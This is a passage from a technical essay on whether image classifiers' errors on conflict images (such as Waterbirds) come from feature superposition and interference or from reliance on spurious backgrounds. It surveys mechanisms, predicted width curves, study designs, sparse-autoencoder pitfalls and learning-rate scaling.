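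These errors come from a spurious correlation, because water counts as evidence for a waterbird. They also come from interference, because the later layer reads only the "waterbird" direction and gives water no weight of its own. The readout is

$$(\text{waterbird}) + 0.3\,(\text{water}).$$

A network that stored the two features at right angles and gave water a weight of 0.3 would produce the same scores and make the same errors on every image. Error rates at a single width therefore can't distinguish the two networks.

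### Whether extra width removes the overlap

More dimensions would let the network separate "water" from "waterbird", but whether it does so depends on the training objective. In a reconstruction task, the overlap between the two features creates an error of 0.3 in the "waterbird" readout for every landbird on water. A network with enough dimensions can avoid this error by storing the features at right angles. Prieto and colleagues found that clusters of related words weakened as the layer grew from 200 to 800 units.

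Weight decay had the opposite effect and brought the clusters back. Giving each of 10,000 words a direction of length 1 requires a squared weight norm of about 10,000. In a layer with 800 units, a network that relies entirely on correlations between words needs only about 800. Because weight decay penalizes large weights, it can favor overlap even when there is room to reduce it.

A classifier trained by ERM may have no reason to remove the overlap. Suppose the bird's own traits always add 1 to the score for the correct label, while the background adds 0.3 to the score for whichever label it suggests. The score for the correct label is then 1.3 on majority images and 0.7 on conflict images. With a majority fraction of 0.95, the average logistic loss is

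$$0.95 \times 0.241 + 0.05 \times 0.403 \approx 0.249,$$

compared with 0.313 if the background adds nothing. Overlap lowers the training loss, and the layer's width does not appear in the calculation. Making the layer wider would therefore leave the network with the same incentive to use the background.

If the conflict images carry half the total weight, as they do under group reweighting, the average loss with overlap is 0.322. Overlap now raises the loss, so a wider network might use the extra width to separate the features. Separating them reduces the loss less if the network becomes large enough to memorize the conflict images. Pretraining could also separate the features if its labels require the network to distinguish water from the birds on it.

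### Memorized images need room too

Networks can also store memorized training examples in superposition. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the usual toy model on limited numbers of examples. The data had 10,000 features, and the network had two hidden units.

With few training examples, the network gave each example its own direction and spaced them evenly around a circle. With many examples, it represented five general features and mostly ignored the rest. Test loss peaked between these two regimes. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the pattern, though his networks switched to general features at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. In further experiments, he found that the switch happened once each feature had appeared about ten times.

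Memorized examples are well suited to superposition because only one is active at a time. But crowding them together requires large weights. Suppose $T$ examples that share no features have directions of length $r$, evenly spaced around a circle. To reconstruct one example without also activating its neighbors, the network needs

$$r^2\left(1 - \cos\frac{360^\circ}{T}\right) \geq 1 .$$

For 10 examples, $r^2$ must be at least 5.2, and for 30 it must be about 46. With one dimension per example, $r^2 = 1$ is enough. Extra width can therefore allow memorization with a smaller weight norm.

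This matters for the minimum-norm argument, in which a large network relies on the background because it can easily memorize the images that don't fit. If more room makes memorization even easier, reducing crowding could increase the error on new conflict images. Nobody has shown this in an image classifier, and Henighan and colleagues' networks had no labels or minority groups. But their test loss did rise with the number of hidden units for some training set sizes, though this also depended on weight decay and training time.

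Memorized examples can also take room from general features. When Jermyn repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000, the network stored that example and four general features, rather than the usual five general features. Reweighting conflict images has a similar effect to repeating them, so a narrow network might memorize some of them instead of learning a useful bird feature. A wider network might have room for both, which would lower the error.

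### The curve each mechanism predicts

The predictions below are for new conflict images, with depth, data and training time held constant.

| Mechanism | Effect of extra width | Predicted error as width grows |
|---|---|---|
| Interference between represented features | Reduces overlap once the network represents all the features | Flat below the critical width, then falls |
| Reliance on the background under ERM | Does not change the incentive to use it | High and roughly flat |
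| Memorization of conflict images under reweighting | Lets the network fit these images without a core feature | Rises, then levels off |
| Loss of rare features between updates | Helps the network retain them | Flat, then falls |
| Failure to learn a combination of features | Provides more units that can start learning it | Falls, possibly in a sudden drop |
| Helpful overlap under ERM | Adds room that the network has no incentive to use | Roughly flat |
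| Helpful overlap under reweighting | Lets the network separate the features | Falls, unless the network memorizes the conflict images |
| Memorized examples in superposition | Makes memorization cheaper and leaves more room for general features | Rises or falls, depending on which effect is stronger |

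## How to design a study that separates the two causes

Several of these mechanisms would produce the same curve, so a study that varies only width can't distinguish them. It also has to vary the strength of the correlation and the *feature load*, which is the number of features a layer has to represent. No published study appears to have varied all three together on images.

Two studies come fairly close to this design. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) compared ResNets of different widths and depths on CelebA, averaging over 30 runs. It found no systematic relationship between size and whether a network generalized by a rule or by similarity to training examples. It also varied the strength of a spurious correlation, but apparently in separate experiments. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, varied model size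 together with the share of possible combinations that appeared in training, but they studied language tasks. A design that varies all three factors on images is therefore still a proposal, though most of its parts can come from existing work.

### Three factors to vary

Width is the simplest of the three. Researchers would multiply the number of channels in every layer by the same factor and keep the depth constant.

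To vary the majority fraction, researchers would train *twin* networks of the same width from the same starting weights. One twin would be trained on correlated data, such as images of birds whose backgrounds agree with the label 95% of the time, and the other on balanced data, in which the backgrounds agree 50% of the time. Both datasets should contain the same birds and the same number of images. Pasting the same birds onto different backgrounds meets this condition, but the subsampling that Sagawa and colleagues used doesn't, because it balanced the groups by discarding over 95% of the images.

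The load could be the number of classes or the number of objects in each picture. Adding classes increases $v$, the number of features that the layer has to represent, while adding objects increases $k$, the number that are active at the same time. In the earlier calculation with random directions, the error in reading one feature depends on $k$ and $m$ but not on $v$, so adding objects should have a more direct effect. Adding classes matters more for the output layer. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers.

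Both changes also make the task harder for reasons unrelated to crowding. Extra classes require finer distinctions, and extra objects can hide the bird. Extra objects could also weaken the background cue by covering part of the forest. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) cites evidence that networks favor features that cover more of the image.

One way around this is to use the same cluttered pictures at every load. Each might show a bird and eight small objects, and the network would have to name the bird and either none, four or all eight of the objects. Requiring it to name more objects would increase the training pressure to represent them. The extra labels might also teach the network useful features, which would lower the error, so an increase in error would be stronger evidence of crowding than a decrease would be against it.

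Testing every combination of five widths, two majority fractions, three loads and five random seeds would require training 150 networks, which is manageable if the images are small.

### What twin networks have shown so far

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained networks on "clean" and "skewed" versions of three image datasets. For Waterbirds, the clean version pairs each bird with a random background. In the skewed version, they gave 15/16 of the images a background that matches the label in one experiment, and 127/128 in another. The remaining images have random backgrounds, and about half of those also match if land and water are equally common. The majority fractions, meaning the overall shares of images with matching backgrounds, are then about 0.97 and 0.996.

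They then tested every network on images with random backgrounds. The results below are averages over five runs of networks pretrained on ImageNet:

| Network | Clean training | 15/16 skewed | 127/128 skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 2.0% | 9.4% | 19.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 2.1% | 8.5% | 18.2% |
| VGG-11 | 2.5% | 10.7% | 25.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.8% | 3.7% | 10.9% |

About half of these test images are conflict images. If the ResNet-18's error on the other half is between 0% and 2.1%, its overall error of 18.2% implies an error of roughly 34–36% on conflict images.

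The network trained on clean data has as many units as the one trained on skewed data, so 512 channels are clearly enough to recognize these birds against any background. This is good evidence that the correlation causes most of the errors, but it doesn't show how, because skewed data could also change which feature directions overlap. The four networks differ in much more than width, so we can learn little about crowding by comparing them with one another. Repeating the experiment with one architecture at several widths would cover two of the three factors.

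### What each explanation predicts

The predictions below are for errors on conflict images when the networks are trained by ERM.

| What changes | If interference causes the errors | If reliance on the background causes the errors |
|---|---|---|
| More width | Error falls in both twins, once the layer represents all the features | No fixed direction in the correlated twin; little change in the balanced twin |
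| Higher majority fraction | Little change, unless the correlation alters the overlaps | Error rises |
| Higher load | Error rises in both twins | Little change in the balanced twin |
| Width and majority fraction | The gap between the twins stays small | A gap remains at every width and may grow or shrink |
| Width and load | Load does the most harm in narrow networks | Any effect of load is similar at every width |
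| Majority fraction and load | Load has a similar effect in both twins | The gap grows if load makes the birds harder to recognize |

Theory and experiments do not show that width consistently raises or lowers reliance on shortcuts. Large networks can memorize conflict images instead of learning from them, but small networks also use shortcuts. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) used a low-capacity network to find them. The training images that this network could master tended to contain a shortcut, and giving those images less weight made a larger network rely less on the shortcut. The gap between the twins is therefore the evidence for reliance on the background, whether or not it grows with width.

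For interference, the most distinctive prediction is how width and load combine. The earlier formula for random directions gives the following error rates for reading one feature:

| Width $m$ | 20 active features | 40 active features | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.2% | 21.5% | 8.3 |
| 400 | 1.3% | 5.7% | 4.4 |
| 1,600 | 0.0004% | 0.08% | 0.08 |

Doubling the load increases the error substantially at $m = 100$ but barely at $m = 1{,}600$. The error depends only on $m/k$, so error curves for different loads should coincide when plotted against that ratio.

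Real curves may not line up so neatly. Shi and colleagues cite a result that a single linear readout needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features to work for every combination of them. A more elaborate decoder, with a suitable encoder, needs a width only about linear in that number. So if the errors come from a few unlucky combinations, doubling the number of active features might require up to four times the width.

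### An invented example

Suppose researchers train narrow and wide twins and measure the error on conflict images. These numbers are made up:

| Training data | Narrow network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 40% | 42% |
| Balanced | 22% | 9% |
| Gap (points) | 18 | 33 |

The balanced twins show that width has a large effect. On the simplest reading, as width increases, errors related to capacity fall by 13 points and errors from reliance on the background rise by 15, so the total hardly changes. A width sweep on the correlated data alone would show an almost flat curve and suggest that width makes no difference.

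This wouldn't yet show that superposition caused the 13-point fall. The wide network may have learned rare features that the narrow one missed, or a better way to recognize birds. Varying the load can help separate these explanations from superposition. If doubling the load raised the balanced error from 22% to 35% in the narrow network but only from 9% to 11% in the wide one, that would suggest that the narrow network lacks capacity. If both errors rose by about five points instead, better features would be a more likely reason for the wide network's advantage.

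Even the first pattern could have another cause, because a narrow network under a higher load might drop the webbed-feet feature completely. To attribute the errors to superposition, researchers would have to show that the narrow network represents webbed feet, that the feature's direction overlaps with the directions of other features active in the misclassified images, and that this overlap shrinks as width increases.

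The subtraction also rests on some assumptions. It treats each error as having one cause, but a network might misclassify some gulls for either reason. If the two causes act independently, and the balanced error measures one of them, then reliance on the background causes an error on a share $s$ of the images, where

$$0.40 = 1 - (1 - 0.22)(1 - s).$$

This gives $s = 23\%$ for the narrow network, and the same calculation gives 36% for the wide one. Reliance still rises with width, but both estimates are higher than the 18 and 33 points that subtraction gives.

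A more serious assumption is that the twins differ only in how they use the background. Training on correlated data could also leave a network with a worse webbed-feet feature, or push that feature's direction away from "forest". The balanced twin's error would then be the wrong baseline, because the correlated twin would have different capacity-related errors. Comparing twins can't detect this, so researchers also need to look inside individual networks.

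### Swapping the background

The simplest intervention is to keep the bird and replace the background. *MiMu* (2025) describes a standard version called Mixed-Rand, in which researchers train a network on natural photographs and test it on objects with backgrounds from randomly chosen classes. *MiMu* also tested random watermarks and found that networks relied on them less than on backgrounds. When both cues were present, performance often fell between the results for each cue alone. Swapping backgrounds therefore measures reliance on the background and can miss reliance on other cues.

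A single swap can't separate the two explanations any better than removing the background can. Using many backgrounds of each type would be more informative. Researchers could paste one gull onto 20 forests and 20 lakes, and then compare two quantities:

- the difference between the average "waterbird" score on lakes and in forests;
- the spread of the scores among the 20 forests.

A shortcut should mainly produce a difference between the average scores, while random interference should mainly spread the scores out, because each forest contains different incidental objects. The variance from interference should fall roughly as $1/m$. Some networks produce larger scores than others, so to compare widths, researchers would first divide each network's scores by the difference between its scores for waterbirds and landbirds on plain backgrounds.

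This test has two weaknesses. Some forests look more typical than others, so a network that uses the background will also produce some spread. If "forest" overlaps strongly with "webbed feet", interference will shift the average, just as a shortcut would.

### Retraining only the last layer

Another intervention is to retrain the last layer on balanced data, much as Menon and colleagues did. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) tested this on a small convolutional network with colored images of handwritten digits, varying how often the color agreed with the label. When they agreed in 99.5% or 100% of training images, worst-group accuracy before retraining was 0%. Retraining only the last layer on images with random colors still gave strong results, and at correlations below 95% it brought accuracy close to that of a network trained without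 any correlation.

So a network can misclassify every image in its worst group and still encode the core feature in a usable form. Digits are a very easy case, though, because the network's features may be enough to tell them apart even if training never adapted those features to shape.

Tsoy and Konstantinov got more complicated results on harder images. They trained two networks side by side that shared some layers, instead of retraining the last layer afterwards. The shared layers learned from one version of the data, and the remaining layers of the second network learned from the other. Each part therefore had the same amount of training, and the last layer could adapt gradually as the features changed.

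Combining the shares that they report with the overall error rates gives approximate results for a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds with the 127/128 skew:

| Training data for the earlier layers | Training data for the last layer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 2.1% |
| Clean | Skewed | About 2% |
| Skewed | Clean | About 7% |
| Skewed | Skewed | 18.2% |

Skewed data did almost no harm when only the last layer learned from it. When the earlier layers had already learned from skewed data, training the last layer on the same data added another 11 points of error. The share of the error that comes from the last layer therefore depends on which layers are switched to skewed data first. The earlier layers account for about a third of the increase if they are switched first, and nearly all of it if they are switched second. Tsoy and Konstantinov define a separate measure for each order.

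Across all three datasets and four architectures, training the last layer on clean data removed 67% to 88% of the additional error. This supports the shortcut explanation, though, as noted earlier, a new last layer can also cancel some kinds of overlap. The remaining error, 5 points in the ResNet-18, is more relevant to superposition. It means that skewed training made the core features less useful, which Tsoy and Konstantinov call *core feature forgetting*. The network may have dropped those features or stored them with more interference. Measuring the remaining error at several widths would show whether it depends on how much room the network has for features. If it stayed at 5 points from a quarter to four times the standard width, lack of room would be an unlikely cause.

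### Removing the overlap

A direct test of interference would remove the overlap and leave everything else in the network unchanged. The nearest published work seems to be *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025), which scores the interference between two features from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (fully aligned). The researchers tried to reduce interference by putting SoLU, an activation function designed to reduce superposition in language models, into the bottlenecks of small image classifiers. But changing the activation function also affects what the network learns, so a change in accuracy wouldn't show that reduced overlap was responsible.

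Editing a trained network would isolate the effect better. Researchers could adjust the weights the next layer uses to read "webbed feet" so that the forest no longer contributes to that reading, and leave unchanged the weights that carry the forest forward. They would need to do this in a hidden layer, because at the last layer the class score adds up all the contributions, so there is no separate reading of webbed feet to correct.

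Suppose, in another made-up case, that the score for "waterbird" is the webbed-feet reading minus half the forest reading, and that the forest lowers the webbed-feet reading by 0.6. The results for a gull in a forest would be:

| Edit | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | Landbird |
| Remove the overlap | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | Waterbird |
| Remove the forest's direct weight | 0.4 | Waterbird |
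| Remove both | 1 | Waterbird |

Either edit corrects the label, because the error depends on both the overlap and the direct weight. Researchers who tried only one edit would conclude that they had found the cause, but their answer would depend on which edit they chose. They should make each edit alone and both together. They should also make changes of the same size in random directions, to check whether any change that large would correct the label.

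### Predicting errors from the angles between features

If interference causes errors, the angles between feature directions should predict which combinations of features a network gets wrong. Lu and colleagues tested this in language models. They estimated a direction for each concept from examples of that concept and then calculated a score for each combination,

$$CI = \max_{i \in S}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} |\cos(a_i, a_j)|,$$

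where $S$ is the set of directions relevant to the combination. For two concepts with one direction each, the score simply ranks pairs by how close they are to lying on the same line. Calculating it doesn't require running the model on the combination itself.

The first experiments used small networks that translate commands such as "jump left twice" into actions. The networks had layers of 8, 12, 32 or 64 units. Each training set had 100,000 examples and covered between 4% and 80% of the possible commands. Higher scores went with more errors in every network whose accuracy was between 20% and 99%, and this relationship also held among commands of the same length.

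They then tested Llama-3.2-3B, a language model, on questions that combine two facts, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They kept only the questions for which the model knew both facts separately. When they grouped the questions by score, the correlation between score and accuracy across groups was −0.855. Correlations are usually stronger between group averages than between individual items, so the score is probably a weaker guide to any single question.

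The method would adapt well to birds and backgrounds. Researchers could estimate the direction for each species from birds on plain backgrounds and the direction for each scene from pictures without birds. They would keep only the species that the network recognizes on a plain background, to ensure that it represents them. The Waterbirds dataset has two labels and two backgrounds, too few to test a prediction, but 50 species and 20 kinds of scene would give 1,000 combinations.

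This is best done with networks trained on balanced data, where every combination of object and background is equally common. If gulls seldom appear in forests during training, that could change the angle between the gull and forest directions and also cause errors in some other way. With balanced data, frequency can't explain a relationship between angles and errors, but similarity still could. A white gull and a snowy scene may have close directions because they look alike, and the gull may be hard to see for the same reason. It would help to check whether the relationship weakens as the network gets wider, since the pictures look the same at every width.

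The score also doesn't distinguish positive from negative overlaps, and this distinction matters for the gull. In reconstruction networks, Elimadi associates harmful interference with positive overlaps, which make absent features appear active. A negative overlap can hide a feature that is present. Prieto and colleagues found that positive overlap between correlated features can help, but they note that it fits the signal less well when correlations in the test data differ from those in the training data. Conflict images are an extreme case of this difference, so researchers should record the sign of each overlap and test its effect on each group separately.

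### When sparse autoencoders mislead

SAEs are the usual tool for finding feature directions, but they are least reliable when features are correlated, as they are in Waterbirds. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied the effect of a setting called *L0*, the average number of dictionary items the SAE uses per input.

In their smallest example, five features had directions at right angles, with two features active on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. With L0 set to 2, the SAE found all five directions. With L0 set to 1.8, the directions it found for the other four all contained some of the first feature's direction, even though the researchers started the SAE from the correct answer. When they made the correlations negative, those four directions contained a negative amount of the first feature's direction instead.

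This means an SAE can show overlap that the network doesn't have. If its L0 is too low, the SAE might mix "water" into "waterbird" in a network trained on correlated data, but it would be less likely to do so in the matching network trained on balanced data. Researchers would then conclude that correlated training had increased superposition, when only the SAE's errors had increased. Using the same L0 for every network wouldn't solve the problem, because the right L0 could also change with width.

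Reconstruction error doesn't reveal the mistake, because an SAE allowed too few active latents reconstructs the data better by mixing correlated features. In a larger example with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set L0 to 5. The incorrect SAE had an error of 2.73, while one with the true directions had an error of 4.88. Gorton and Lewis compared SAE errors to measure superposition, and this result is another reason for caution about that method.

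Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the L0 at which the dictionary's directions overlap least on average, which was the correct value in their toy examples. But in a study whose main outcome is overlap, choosing the setting with the least overlap could bias the result. Researchers could more safely estimate the directions for "webbed feet", "forest" and "water" without an SAE, by averaging activations over pictures that have each feature and subtracting the average over pictures that don't. If the pictures are composites, researchers control what each one contains, so they can balance the backgrounds even for a network trained on correlated data.

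A dictionary item can also point along a feature's line without detecting the feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network with known features. In a well-trained SAE, 22 features had a dictionary item with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90, but for two of those features, the item was never active when the feature was present. In a poorly trained SAE, this was true for 17 of 22. Some of these false matches had an absolute cosine of almost exactly 1.

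Many of them came from pairs of features stored in opposite directions, like "webbed feet" and "forest" in the smallest toy example. An item that points exactly opposite to a feature also has an absolute cosine of 1 with it, so in a bird classifier the closest match for "webbed feet" could be an item that detects forests. Researchers can catch such mismatches by keeping the sign of the cosine and checking that the item is active on pictures with webbed feet and that removing it changes the label. Bal's results come mostly from one toy model, so the percentages may not apply to image classifiers.

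### Making different widths comparable

Researchers running a width sweep have to choose a learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and no choice is neutral. *LpWM* (2026), a paper on networks that predict how an environment will change, warns that using one learning rate at every width can confound the effects of width with those of optimization.

With standard starting weights, theory predicts that training becomes unstable if the learning rate falls more slowly than $1/m$ as the width $m$ grows. But if it falls as fast as $1/m$, the hidden layers of very wide networks hardly change during training and learn almost no new features. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) showed that with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the learning rate can fall as slowly as $1/\sqrt{m}$.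 The class scores then grow with width, but training stays stable and the hidden layers keep learning. Squared error does not allow this slower decrease.

When a network becomes 16 times as wide, these rules divide its learning rate by 16 or by 4. The difference matters because the learning rate also affects how much a network relies on shortcuts. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) found that larger learning rates made networks rely less on spurious features across many architectures and datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA.

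Their explanation is that a network learns the shortcut first, and a large learning rate then makes its scores grow quickly. The network becomes very confident even on the conflict images it gets wrong, so these mistakes come to make up most of the loss. Suppose 5% of the images are conflict images and the network follows the background. If its score for the label the background suggests is 1, the conflict images contribute about 18% of the total logistic loss, and if the score is 5, they contribute about 98%. Training then pushes strongly against the shortcut, as if someone had given the conflict images more weight.

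If a sweep lowers the learning rate as width increases, the lower rate could therefore make wide networks rely more on the background even if width itself had no effect. Larger learning rates also made activations more compressible, meaning that fewer units carried most of the activation, so the learning rate may also affect how crowded the features are.

*Maximal update parametrization*, or μP, is the usual remedy. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) introduced it to scale the starting weights and learning rates so that every layer learns as much as possible while keeping activations and class scores from diverging. Researchers choose a learning rate at one width, and μP determines the rates for the others. *LpWM* found that the chosen rate usually worked at other widths. A study of spurious correlations should still try several learning rates at each width, because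 a rate that gives good average accuracy at every width may still lead models of different widths to rely on the background to different degrees.

Networks trained with μP can behave very similarly across widths. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained networks on CIFAR-5m, a set of 5 million small images, using each image once. Networks with widths as small as 128 had nearly the same losses as much wider ones, and their individual predictions agreed closely too. On ImageNet, networks with widths near 512 came close to this over four passes through the data. If more width no longer changes the predictions, interference probably has little effect on typical images at those widths. A sweep should therefore include networks much narrower than these.

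This consistency weakened when Vyas and colleagues trained on the same images many times. The networks overfitted, differences between widths grew, and wider networks were no longer always better. Waterbirds is so small that any network trained to completion on it sees each image many times. Pasting the birds onto a new background at every step would reduce this repetition, though the birds would still repeat.

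Researchers also have to decide when to stop training. Wide networks often fit the data faster, so after the same number of steps they may have memorized more. Comparing networks at the same average training loss is fairer, but they may still differ in which images they get wrong. A network with 5% training error could be misclassifying every conflict image or 5% of each group. The comparison should therefore also match training error on conflict images, and include a point before any network has fitted all the conflict images.

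Stopping training early has its own risk, because unfinished training can look like superposition. Bal trained toy networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions, enough for each feature to have its own direction. When each feature was active in only 1% of inputs, about 82% of features still appeared to share dimensions after 1,500 steps, but none did after 8,000. Rare features take longer to separate because they appear in few batches. The features that matter for gulls in forests are rare in correlated data, so researchers should measure overlap at several points in training. If the overlap keeps shrinking while the width stays the same, lack of room did not cause it.

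The study should measure the effective dimension of the activations at every width, load and majority fraction, to confirm that they use the added width. This also tests whether the load factor works, because a network that has to name eight objects as well as the bird should use more dimensions than one that names only the bird. If it doesn't, the extra labels may not have made the layer more crowded.

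The study needs enough test images and seeds. In the invented example, with 1,000 conflict images, the 15-point increase in the gap would have a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the choice of images alone would be very unlikely to produce it. The 2-point increase under correlated training would have a standard error of 2.2 points and could easily be chance. Differences between training runs add to this uncertainty. Sagawa et al. and Pham et al. averaged the error over the last 10 epochs (passes through the training data) to reduce noise.

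Narrow networks need more seeds than wide ones because their results vary more between runs. Vyas and colleagues found that this variation shrinks in proportion to width. Averaging the outputs of several narrow networks removes most of it. Averaging also helps show how many of the errors come from chance differences between runs, as it did when Duzgun and colleagues combined narrow networks.
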